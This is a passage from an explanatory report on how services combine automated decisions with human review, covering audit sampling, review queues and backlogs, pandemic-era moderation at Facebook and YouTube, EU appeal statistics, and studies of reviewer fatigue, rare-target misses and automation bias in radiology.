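Lykouris and Weng also consider software that starts without estimates of how harmful each type of post is and learns only from the posts that people review. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. The software starts with the correct rate for text but has no data on videos. Text posts stay relevant far longer, so more of them join the review queue, and the scheduling rule gives priority to the type with more posts waiting. As a result, reviewers almost certainly never see a video, and the software leaves all videos up because it has no evidence that they are harmful.

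This can also happen without such an unlucky queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a system in which a language model answers questions and some are passed to experts. The system finds out whether an answer was correct only if an expert reviews it. They warn that a system that overestimates the model's accuracy early on may cut off the feedback it needs to correct itself.

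A service that trusts a model too much can go on doing so indefinitely, because it stops collecting the expert checks that would correct it. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time when it reports "high confidence", and the service wants experts to take over whenever accuracy is below 80%. If the first three answers that experts check are right, which has a 34% chance, the service will estimate the accuracy at 100%. It then stops sending such answers to experts and never learns that three in ten are wrong. If the first three had been wrong, it would have kept sending them, and further checks would soon have corrected the estimate.

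The records of such a service would look reassuring because they would show experts correcting mistakes every day. But all of those mistakes would be in cases the model had referred to them. The error rate in those cases can't be used to estimate the error rate in the rest, because the model chose which cases to refer.

Saketos and colleagues propose that the service assume the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the evidence so far. When few answers at a confidence level have been reviewed, new answers at that level go to experts until there is enough evidence that they are accurate. Lykouris and Weng let the software occasionally send reviewers a post mainly to learn from its label, and that post goes to the front of the queue. They prefer this to reserving some staff for labelling, which can't adapt to changes in the number of posts and may waste reviewers' time.

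Both methods are efficient, but they look for errors where the software has too little data. They also assume that accuracy, or the harm typical of each type of post, stays the same. Suppose users invent a coded threat that the software files under a type of harmless joke it has seen thousands of times. Because the software already has plenty of data on those jokes, it would not request more.

### How an audit sample finds them

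A random audit sample covers this gap because the coded threats have the same chance of selection as any other post.

Suppose the software handles 10,000 posts, passes 1,000 to moderators and decides 9,000 itself. Its probabilities imply that 90 of the automatic decisions (1%) are wrong, but the true number is 450 (5%). To check this estimate, the service has moderators review 200 of the 9,000 posts, chosen at random. They should find about ten errors, compared with about two if the software's estimate were correct.

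The service could decide in advance to investigate if the moderators find six or more errors. With an error rate of 5%, it would investigate about 93% of the time. With a rate of 1%, it would raise a false alarm less than 2% of the time. If the moderators find ten errors, the service can conclude that the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%. This estimate is rough, but it is enough to show that the software's confidence can't be trusted and that the deferral rule has been using the wrong values of *p*. The service can then recalibrate the probabilities and send more cases to people.

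These 200 reviews are valuable because they can improve future decisions. Each has a small chance of correcting an error, and together they take up a fifth of the review slots. Under the deferral rule, most of those slots would go to harder cases. But if the audit leads the service to fix a fault that affects 360 posts in every 10,000, the fix will soon prevent far more errors than the 200 displaced reviews could have.

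The moderators should judge the sampled posts without seeing what the software decided. Experiments on over-reliance suggest that some moderators would otherwise accept the software's mistakes, and the audit would then underestimate the error rate. A second moderator should judge at least some of the same posts, because real reviewers make mistakes, although Lykouris and Weng assume they don't. Where the two moderators disagree, a specialist can decide, which also gives the service an estimate of *q*.

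A random sample often misses rare errors. If one automatic decision in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 200 will contain no errors about 82% of the time. For child abuse or credible threats, even one error in 1,000 may be far too many. The service then needs a much larger sample, or a second one drawn only from the types of post where an error would do the most harm. It also has to keep sampling after a good result, because users change what they post and companies replace their models.

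## What happens when cases exceed review capacity

Deferred cases and audit samples compete for the same reviewers, and a service can run short of reviewers even if they all work flawlessly. Turnaround time (the wait plus the review) depends heavily on utilisation, the share of reviewers' available time that cases take up.

If reviewers have 100 hours a day and the cases that arrive need 105, the backlog grows by five hours a day. After 30 days it amounts to 150 hours of work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review, has an equation for this, with every amount in hours of review time:

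new backlog = max(0, old backlog + new work − capacity)

The zero is there because a backlog can't be negative. Reviewers who run out of cases on a quiet day can't save the spare hours for a busy one, so a queue can form even when they have enough time on average. Suppose they have 10 hours a day, and cases need 5 hours one day and 13 the next. The average is 9, but three hours of work remain after every busy day.

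### Why waits grow so fast

The simplest standard model of a queue has one reviewer, who takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and review times vary at random, following an exponential distribution. Let *s* be the average review time, *a* the average number of cases that arrive per minute, *N* the average number of cases waiting or under review, and *T* the average turnaround time. Utilisation, *u*, is *a* × *s*.

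A new case finds *N* others ahead of it on average, so its turnaround time is *T* = (*N* + 1) × *s*. Little's law, a general rule about queues, adds that *N* = *a* × *T*. For example, if two cases arrive per minute and each stays for ten minutes, there will be 20 in the system. Putting the second equation into the first gives *T* = *uT* + *s*, and therefore:

*T* = *s* / (1 − *u*)

The denominator is the share of time the reviewer is idle. Halving that share doubles the turnaround time, which grows without limit as the share approaches zero. The table applies the formula to a reviewer who needs one minute per case.

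| Cases per hour | Utilisation | Idle time per hour | Average turnaround |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 50% | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 3 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 59.4 | 99% | 36 seconds | 100 minutes |

Going from 30 to 48 cases an hour adds three minutes to the average turnaround time, while going from 57 to 59.4 adds 80 minutes. At 60 cases an hour, the average never stabilizes and the queue tends to keep growing. Six idle minutes an hour, which a manager might see as waste, are the reviewer's only chance to catch up after a busy spell.

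When many reviewers share a queue, waits are much shorter at the same utilisation because each case goes to whoever is free first. But as utilisation (*u*) approaches 100%, the wait still grows roughly in proportion to 1 / (1 − *u*).

### Moving one queue to Texas

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to test changes to its review queues before making them. In one example, reviewers in Texas handle queue A, while reviewers in India and the Philippines handle queues B and C. Facebook considers moving queue B to Texas, perhaps because of time zones. The table shows the forecast for Texas, with idle hours calculated from the other figures.

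| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewer hours available | 1,660 | 1,660 |
| Hours of cases | 1,601 | 1,653 |
| Idle hours | 59 | 7 |
| Utilisation | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Average turnaround | 189 seconds | 1,343 seconds |

The move adds only 52 hours of work, or about 3%, but average turnaround rises from three minutes to 22. The simple formula comes close to predicting this, since idle time shrinks by a factor of 8.4 and turnaround grows by a factor of 7.1.

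Texas would also recover more slowly from a surge. Makhijani and colleagues mention a case in which 200 extra hours of work enter a queue. Texas could clear that work in three or four periods of this length if it had 59 idle hours in each, but it would need almost 29 periods if it had seven.

The example is more useful for showing the size of the effect than for measuring Facebook's real waits. The reviewer and case hours are based on historical data, but the plots use simulated data, with the scales disguised to protect company secrets. The paper gives no figures for India and the Philippines, where the load would have dropped, so the move might have helped there.

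Facebook could not simply have used the formula either. Makhijani and colleagues explain that standard queueing theory assumes that cases arrive and reviewers work at steady rates, and that there are enough reviewers to handle them. Neither was true at Facebook. The theory they considered also assumes that the harm from delaying a case is known when it arrives, but nobody knows how severe a post is until someone reviews it, and its audience changes while it waits. The simulator avoids these assumptions by replaying past cases and reviewers' actual schedules.

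Utilisation is hard to measure because Facebook could estimate reviewers' inactive periods only from signs such as a lack of mouse or keyboard activity. Small measurement errors matter near full capacity. If true utilisation in Texas were 99.3% instead of 99.6%, reviewers there would have nearly twice as much idle time.

An average turnaround time also means little when the service ranks its cases, because those at the top may wait seconds while those at the bottom may never be reviewed. Makhijani and colleagues warn that this can happen to cases in a low-priority queue if its reviewers also qualify for a more important one. For some urgent reports, they tested a formula that adds a bonus for time already spent waiting. A larger bonus meant that fewer cases missed their deadline, but the most urgent ones waited longer. A time limit like the one Baltruschat and colleagues tested for X-rays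 would involve the same trade-off.

### Five ways to respond

Suppose 1,200 cases arrive every day and reviewers have time for 1,000. The service can respond in five ways.

| Response | Effect on errors | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Hire more reviewers | None, once the new staff know the job | Whoever pays them |
| Let cases wait | Correct decisions come too late to prevent some of the harm | Anyone waiting for a decision |
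| Shorten each review | Reviewers may make more mistakes of both kinds, on any of the 1,200 cases | Hardly anyone, unless a second reviewer checks |
| Raise the threshold for review | The software's mistakes on the extra 200 cases stand | Owners of wrongly removed posts, but often nobody if a violation stays up |
| Close cases unseen | Violations among the 200 stay up | The person who reported the post, if the service tells them |

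Hiring is the only one of the five that keeps both quality and speed, but it is slow and hard to reverse. EU law doesn't directly require it. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, told the European Parliament that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sets no specific rules on moderation resources. Meta cut staff in 2026.

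Letting cases wait works for a temporary surge. If the shortage lasts, the backlog grows by 200 cases a day, and after 30 days a new case has six days of work ahead of it. A moderation decision made after six days still counts as correct in an accuracy figure, even if most people who would ever see the post have already seen it.

To clear all 1,200 cases, a reviewer who now takes 60 seconds per case would have to take 50. That would eliminate the backlog and make turnaround look good, but losing ten seconds can leave even a rested reviewer with time to read only a comment and not the conversation above it.

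Raising the threshold does the least damage if the software's scores are good, because reviewers then skip the 200 cases where they would have helped least. Lykouris and Weng's rule does this automatically as the queue grows. But a higher threshold can make the figures misleading. With the low-scoring cases gone, reviewers find violations in a larger share of the cases they see. This looks like progress, but only an audit sample would reveal the violations in the cases they skip.

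Closing a case without reviewing it affects errors in much the same way, except that someone has already asked for a review. A hospital that must have a radiologist report every scan can't use either of these last two methods, so a shortage there leads to longer waits or quicker readings.

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes limiting arrivals instead. Each person with a verified identity could submit a set amount for review, and anything beyond that would carry a cost. This limits the reviewers' load, but if too many people need identity checks at once, they have to queue for those before they can join the queue for review. In moderation, a fixed allowance would also hurt the victim of a harassment campaign, who may need to report 50 posts in an evening.

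### March 2020

Until 16 March 2020, nearly 15,000 contractors at 20 sites moderated Facebook's content in person. The NZ Herald reported that Facebook then sent them home on paid leave because of the pandemic and considered the work too sensitive for most of them to do remotely. The company warned users that "we will not get to some reports at all" and that it probably wouldn't review disputed removals a second time. YouTube also lost much of its review capacity.

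YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes a choice between two kinds of error. The company could limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up, or it could let software remove more videos without review, including some harmless ones. It chose the second. In a normal quarter, its reviewers cleared millions of videos that software had flagged, and many videos like these would now come down.

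The table compares the last quarter before most of the effects of the Covid-19 shutdowns with the first full quarter without normal staffing. The figures come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*, Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) and Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020).

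| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| YouTube: appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| YouTube: videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Facebook: action on suicide and self-injury posts | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Instagram: action on suicide and self-injury posts | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Facebook: action on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Instagram: action on hate speech | 808,900 | 3.3 million |

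YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). YouTube said this was more than double the previous quarter's total, and removals for suspected violent extremism or danger to children more than tripled. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

Users appealed roughly 3% of removals in both quarters, so appeals rose in line with removals, even though a larger share of the removals was probably wrong. The 161,000 reinstated videos are a minimum, and the true number of wrongful removals could be many times higher. The figures don't show that half of all 11.4 million removals were wrong, however, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

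YouTube softened the effect on users by assigning extra staff to appeals and mostly not issuing strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. Focusing on appeals was a sensible use of scarce reviewers, since reviewing 325,000 appeals takes far less time than reviewing 11.4 million removals. But reviewing appeals can't catch harmful videos that stay up, because their owners won't appeal. YouTube later went back to relying more on human moderators, according to Search Engine Journal.

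At Facebook, the same shortage led to fewer removals in some areas and more in others. Rosen, a vice president, said the company relies heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury. For hate speech, it had improved its software and expanded automation into more languages, so the software could act on more posts without human review.

The evidence on self-injury is stronger for Instagram than for Facebook. Facebook's count had already fallen from 5 million to 1.7 million in the quarter before, so something else was probably lowering it too. Instagram's count returned to 1.3 million between July and September, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020), as reviewers were coming back. Still, neither company had a comparison group, and the software and what people posted changed during those months.

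The shortage also made errors harder to count. Facebook couldn't always offer appeals, and it didn't calculate the prevalence of nudity or graphic violence that quarter because it prioritized removing harmful posts over measuring them. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that without any appeal from the owners, Facebook still restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorist content. In the previous quarter, when appeals were available, the total was only 199,200. A company can restore a whole batch of posts at once, once it finds the software fault that caused their removal.

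### Reports that nobody reviewed

Facebook's emergency measures continued after the emergency ended. In June 2023 it was still telling some users that "we weren't able to review your report this time", according to Axios, and Meta declined to say how many reports went unreviewed. An Axios journalist had reported several anti-transgender comments, and Facebook removed none of them. After the journalist contacted Facebook's press office, all but three came down, including at least one that Facebook had said it could not review. One person's experience can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that reports closed as low priority can concern real violations.

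A case before the Oversight Board shows how long such a post can stay up. In September 2020 an Instagram user posted a meme that denied facts about the Holocaust, and other users reported it six times. Software handled four of the reports, either classifying the post as harmless or closing the report under rules Meta had introduced to reduce its reviewers' workload during the pandemic. In May 2023 one of the users appealed, and Meta automatically closed the appeal under the same rules. The user then took the case to the Board, and Meta removed the post.

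More reviewers might not have been enough, because people had reviewed two of the six reports and wrongly found no violation. But the automatic closures took away further chances to correct that mistake.

Meta later wrote in its *Holocaust Denial Post* that it no longer used automation to make up for the pandemic shortage. It had changed the settings of the system that closed appeals but kept the internal "COVID-19" label, which was hard to remove. Users whose appeals go through this system now receive a message that the decision is a standard one made by Meta's technology, which is less informative than the old message that reviewers were short of time.

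### Review times in the EU

The Digital Services Act gives users in the EU a right to challenge moderation decisions, and they file enough appeals to strain review staff. Since the law took effect, they have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. Facebook alone received 3.8 million appeals over closed accounts in the first half of 2025, or about 21,000 a day. At five minutes per appeal, that daily volume would occupy about 220 reviewers for a full working day.

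Platforms' published review times can understate how long it takes to deal with everything in a notice. Meta reports medians of 0.9 hours for appeals and 9.2 hours for notices of illegal content. Notices from trusted flaggers, expert organisations that get priority, took 8.4 hours. But Meta stops the clock at the first action, according to its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). If a notice covers two posts and Meta acts on one within 24 hours and the other after seven days, it records the time as 24 hours.

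Medians also hide the slow cases. If 60% of appeals took less than an hour and the other 40% took two months, the median would still be under an hour. TikTok's median time for reports of illegal hate speech in late 2025 was 3.05 hours, according to Social Media Today. It reviewed 88.7% of all user-flagged content within 24 hours, so more than one flagged item in ten waited longer or got no review. A mean would be more useful to outsiders, who could use Little's law to estimate the backlog by multiplying the mean by the number of cases arriving each day.

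Since the second half of 2025, platforms have had to report in a common format. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first such reports from eight large platforms and found problems in all of them. The format's category for appeals that led to no decision includes appeals that users withdrew, so it doesn't measure backlog. Data on individual decisions can be just as hard to interpret. X recorded nearly all of its decisions as made without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. At Pinterest, the median time from the creation of a post to a decision was 372 days, but much of that time could have passed before anyone flagged the post.

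Users who lose an appeal to a platform can take the dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent organisation that does publish its average decision time. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when it received about 12,400 disputes it could handle and took 65 days on average to reach a decision. By Little's law, 34 new disputes a day for 65 days would mean about 2,200 open cases, close to the 2,100 or so that remained undecided at the end of that year.

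Much of that delay may come from the platforms rather than from a shortage of reviewers at the centre. The centre gives platforms 30 days to send the disputed content. They often don't, and the centre may then decide for the user by default, as it did in 72% of its decisions. In the cases it could review, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, though users presumably bring the decisions they think are most clearly wrong.

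The number of disputes within the centre's remit grew ninefold per month over the year, and account suspensions became the largest category. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible suspension cases but could review the content in fewer than 150. Most users who win a suspension case therefore do so without anyone at the centre having seen the post that led to the suspension, and the platform does not have to follow the decision.

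## How reviewers' attention changes with workload and rarity

Even when a reviewer opens a case, she can overlook the problem in it. There are four possible causes. She may have too little time for each case. Her attention may decline over a long session, which is the fatigue people often blame. She may see problems so rarely that she has stopped expecting them. Or she may over-rely on the model, which means accepting its output when her own judgment would have been right.

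Counting both missed problems and false alarms helps separate the effects of workload from those of rarity. Every reviewer has a threshold, which is how suspicious a case has to look before she acts on it. If she raises her threshold, she misses more problems but raises fewer false alarms. If she becomes worse at telling problems from harmless cases, she will tend to make more of both errors. A break may help her tell them apart again, but it won't make her expect a problem she sees twice a year.

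### Less time per case

A radiologist who reads more scans in a shift has less time for each and may stop searching before she has looked everywhere. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) compared recorded errors at one American hospital with the number of CT and MRI scans read per shift. Radiologists made 1.34 errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of 11 to 19 scans, and 3.03 per 1,000 on shifts of 67 to 90.

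The researchers recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift, which would be expensive. Reading 10,000 scans takes about 125 shifts at 80 scans each and about 525 at 19 each. If volume causes the whole difference in errors, the hospital would need about 400 extra shifts to prevent 17 recorded errors. The benefit could be larger, because the hospital's checks caught only a fraction of all errors.

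It could also be smaller. Ivanovic and colleagues couldn't adjust for how complex each scan was, and they chose the group cut-offs that best separated the error rates, which tends to exaggerate differences.

AuntMinnie's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* describes a study of 49 errors in CT reports. On the days the errors occurred, the radiologist's workload averaged 121% of her own usual level. But workload could be above average on those days even if it had no effect on accuracy. At a constant error rate, a radiologist who reads 50 scans one day and 150 the next will make about three quarters of her errors on the busy day, because she reads three quarters of her scans then. Her workload on the day of an error would average 125% of normal.

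The link between heavier workloads and more errors is still fairly well supported. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, cites an analysis of 2.9 million examinations in which radiologists had more major discrepancies on longer shifts and with higher volumes. It is harder to say how much of this comes from haste. Yee reports in *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* that Ivanovic's group had earlier linked errors to higher shift volumes but also to longer reading times. Difficult scans probably take longer and cause more mistakes, so a service can't identify careless reviewers just by looking for the fast ones.

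A content moderator with an hourly quota would be under similar pressure, and an accuracy target might not protect against it. If few posts in her queue break a rule, she can meet the target by passing everything. A target for sensitivity, the share of rule-breaking posts she catches, would be better, but to measure it the service has to know which posts break the rules.

### Decline over a session

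Psychologists call a fall in detection over a session the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* that research of this kind led to rules on breaks. People who check cervical screening samples in England get a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and airport baggage screeners every 20 to 30.

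Mackworth's observers lost their chance to see a signal if their attention slipped for a second. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist has finished with it, so the same lapse may only delay her slightly.

The CO-OPS trial tested whether the decrement matters in English breast screening, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms, working in batches. If both readers go through a batch in the same order and tire, both will be least alert for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, had software randomly assign each batch to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders, so that one reader's last cases were the other's first.

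The trial included 1,194,147 women. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The researchers had hoped for one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, which rules out a gain of that size.

Half of the batches had 35 women or fewer, so readers may not have had time to tire. The 2024 paper therefore joined consecutive batches and followed the same readers through up to 200 women without a 20-minute break. Over that stretch, the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women whom readers wanted to recall fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Cancer detection did not change significantly.

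That result does not rule out a small decline. The odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further women, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, this compounds to odds about 8% lower, with an interval from about 21% lower to 3% higher.

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) did find a decline of this order in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, a Norwegian study of 2.9 million readings. They estimated that sensitivity fell from 88.6% at the tenth woman in a batch to 85.9% at the 150th, while false positives fell from 5.4% to 4.3%. Per 1,000 readings, that is about 0.3 fewer cancers detected and 11 fewer false positives. The sensitivity figures count only cancers that at least one of the two radiologists spotted, so true sensitivity would be lower.

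Since false alarms fell in both countries, the readers had probably raised their thresholds rather than become worse at recognising cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also favour this explanation. The Norwegian radiologists did read faster as they went on, spending a median of 35 seconds on the tenth woman and 23 on the 150th, but Backmann and colleagues attribute only 17% of the effect on cancer detection to this.

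These findings may not apply to people who can't control their own pace. Breast screening readers in England can take a break when they feel tired. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose detection declined over time when images arrived at a high rate, but not at a low or medium rate. A moderator who has to keep up with a fast queue may be more like those screeners than like a radiologist in breast screening.

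*Fatigue in radiology* cites a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked for more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies occurred in 2% of their reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier in the shift.

### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues have studied it in the laboratory by asking volunteers to look for a target among other objects. The effect appears even when volunteers can look for as long as they like and each display stays visible until they reject it, so a momentary lapse of attention can't explain all the misses.

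In Wolfe's explanation, a searcher examines suspicious areas one at a time, deciding whether each is a target and when to give up. When targets are rare, she demands stronger evidence before calling something a target, and she gives up sooner. Both changes make sense when nearly every display is harmless, but they make her more likely to miss the few that aren't.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms under fictitious names, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. The radiologists read so many other scans that the overall prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none reported noticing a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session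 of about three hours, where prevalence was 50%.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. So most of the signs were visible to someone who expected to see them.

The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. If the radiologists had found 88% of the cancers only by lowering their thresholds, false alarms would have risen to about 42% under the standard model of signal detection. They apparently also got better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, perhaps because they searched longer. The estimate is rough because there were only 50 healthy cases.

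The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and had no real patients, so a false alarm would harm no one. Evans and colleagues accept this but say a cleaner test is hardly possible. Radiologists would notice at once if prevalence in a clinic rose to even 10%, and lowering it to 1% in a laboratory would mean having them read thousands of healthy scans. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder with real patients, but that the freedom to raise false alarms might explain part of it.

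A later Swedish study found a similar rise in detection but many more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists had detected 61% of these cancers with a specificity of 98%. When three radiologists read all 758 as a single list, they detected 81%, but their specificity was only 67%. They had no earlier images for comparison, which would make false alarms more likely, and two of the three also co-wrote the paper.

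### A reader for the low-scored scans

Triage by risk score changes how rare cancer is in each reader's pile. Suppose 600 of 100,000 women screened have cancer, and 540 of them are in the tenth of scans with the highest scores. Readers in the English programme must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, so the last column gives the number of cancers per 5,000 scans of each kind.

| | Scans | Cancers | Prevalence | Cancers per 5,000 scans |
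|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top-scored tenth | 10,000 | 540 | 5.4% | 270 |
| The rest | 90,000 | 60 | 0.067% | 3 |
| All scans | 100,000 | 600 | 0.6% | 30 |

A radiologist who read only the low-scored scans would see about three cancers a year instead of 30. If those scans get a single reader, as in MASAI, nobody else would catch a cancer she missed. Misses would also be most likely in these scans if the prevalence effect grows as cancer becomes rarer.

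Nobody knows how much her sensitivity would fall. Evans and colleagues compared a prevalence of 1% with 50%, and thought that moving from 0.3% to 1% was unlikely to make a difference. If they are right, radiologists in ordinary screening may already experience nearly the full effect, and a further drop to 0.067% might change little.

Even a large drop in her sensitivity would lead to fewer extra missed cancers than it seems. If she missed half of the 60 cancers instead of 30%, she would miss 12 more. The readers of the top-scored tenth could make up for that by improving their sensitivity by just over two percentage points, and they might well do so because one in every 19 of their scans has a cancer. They would probably raise more false alarms too. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect this shift when hospitals sort scans by risk, and advise hospitals to monitor both error rates after introducing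 AI.

The hospital could also have all readers work through a mixed list, so that nobody gets a pile with almost no cancers. If the top tenth of scans are read twice and the rest once, about 1% of readings will be of scans with cancer, more than in ordinary screening. But mixing may not help much if readers can see the score, because they will know that a low-scoring scan is almost certainly healthy. DOTmed reports on an eye-tracking study in which low scores appeared to reassure radiologists, who then moved through normal cases faster.

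### Over-reliance on the model

A model's output can save a reviewer effort by directing her attention, but she may then stop searching where the model finds nothing. The output can also make her doubt her own correct judgment. The best-known radiology experiment on this is by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, described in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

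*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11 readers) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5 readers) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of experience got most of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the drop shouldn't be taken as an estimate for hospitals, because the researchers invented the suggestions and a wrong BI-RADS rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer. The table also compares different mammograms, so it can't show how often radiologists would have been right without any suggestion.

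A newer British experiment does answer that question, using real software. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

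Yet their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly marked. This seems odd, since a false mark should make a false alarm more likely. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software marked three areas on a healthy mammogram but put the suspicion of cancer at only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. Perhaps the low numbers reassured them more than the marks alarmed them.

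Eye-tracking somewhat supported the idea that readers search less when the software marks nothing. On the unmarked cancers, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This 6% drop is too small to easily explain the loss of nearly half their sensitivity. They may have looked at some of the cancers and decided to trust the software.

Other recent experiments mostly agree that inexperienced readers are more easily misled. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, including some where the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without the false marks, but in only 23% with them. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% either way. In *The Influence of Large Language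 Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant breast cases, while accuracy stayed about the same among residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation.

Experience may protect better against false marks than against missing ones. An experienced radiologist can look at a marked artery and recognise a harmless variation. When the software marks nothing, she has to search the whole image as if the software weren't there.

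These experiments contain far more AI errors than would occur in a hospital, so they exaggerate the overall harm. Suppose the software marks 85 of 100 cancers. If readers' sensitivity on the other 15 fell as it did in the British experiment, they would miss about five cancers they would otherwise have found. To make up for that, the marks would have to help them find at least five more among the 85, which is plausible for good software. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality, but their overall accuracy still rose from 0.69 to 0.90 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

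When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave radiologists AI support for reading 758 mammograms, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had found before. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The AI's threshold was set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists' decisions shifted towards that threshold.

People do not always trust software more than colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a person) because the AI raised more false alarms.

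### Judging before seeing the output

The obvious remedy for over-reliance is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the model's. The breast radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the cheapest available protection. This makes sense because readers who don't yet know that the software found nothing can't search less because of it.

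There is little direct evidence. PRAIM's safety net worked this way and led radiologists to cancers they had first missed, but the study didn't compare it with showing the marks from the start. CO-OPS allows a rough comparison using human opinions. At 16 of its 46 centres, the system hid the first reader's decision from the second. Those centres found cancer in 0.876% of women and the others in 0.879%, so hiding the decision made no visible difference. But the centres may have differed in other ways, and at the others the second reader had to open the patient's record to see the first decision, which many may not have done.

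Having reviewers answer before they see the model's output is useful even if it doesn't improve their decisions. It lets the service record how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the output, and how often they do the reverse. Without the first answer, the service can't distinguish a reviewer who agrees with the model from one who has stopped looking. Judging first takes longer, however, because reviewers can't use the output to search faster.

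### Planted test cases

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely plant cases with known answers, as they did in their experiment. This would be particularly useful for the reader of low-scored scans. Three real cancers a year are too few to measure her sensitivity, and she might never hear about one she missed. About 80 planted cancers would be enough to estimate it to within about ten percentage points, and would add less than 2% to a workload of 5,000 scans.

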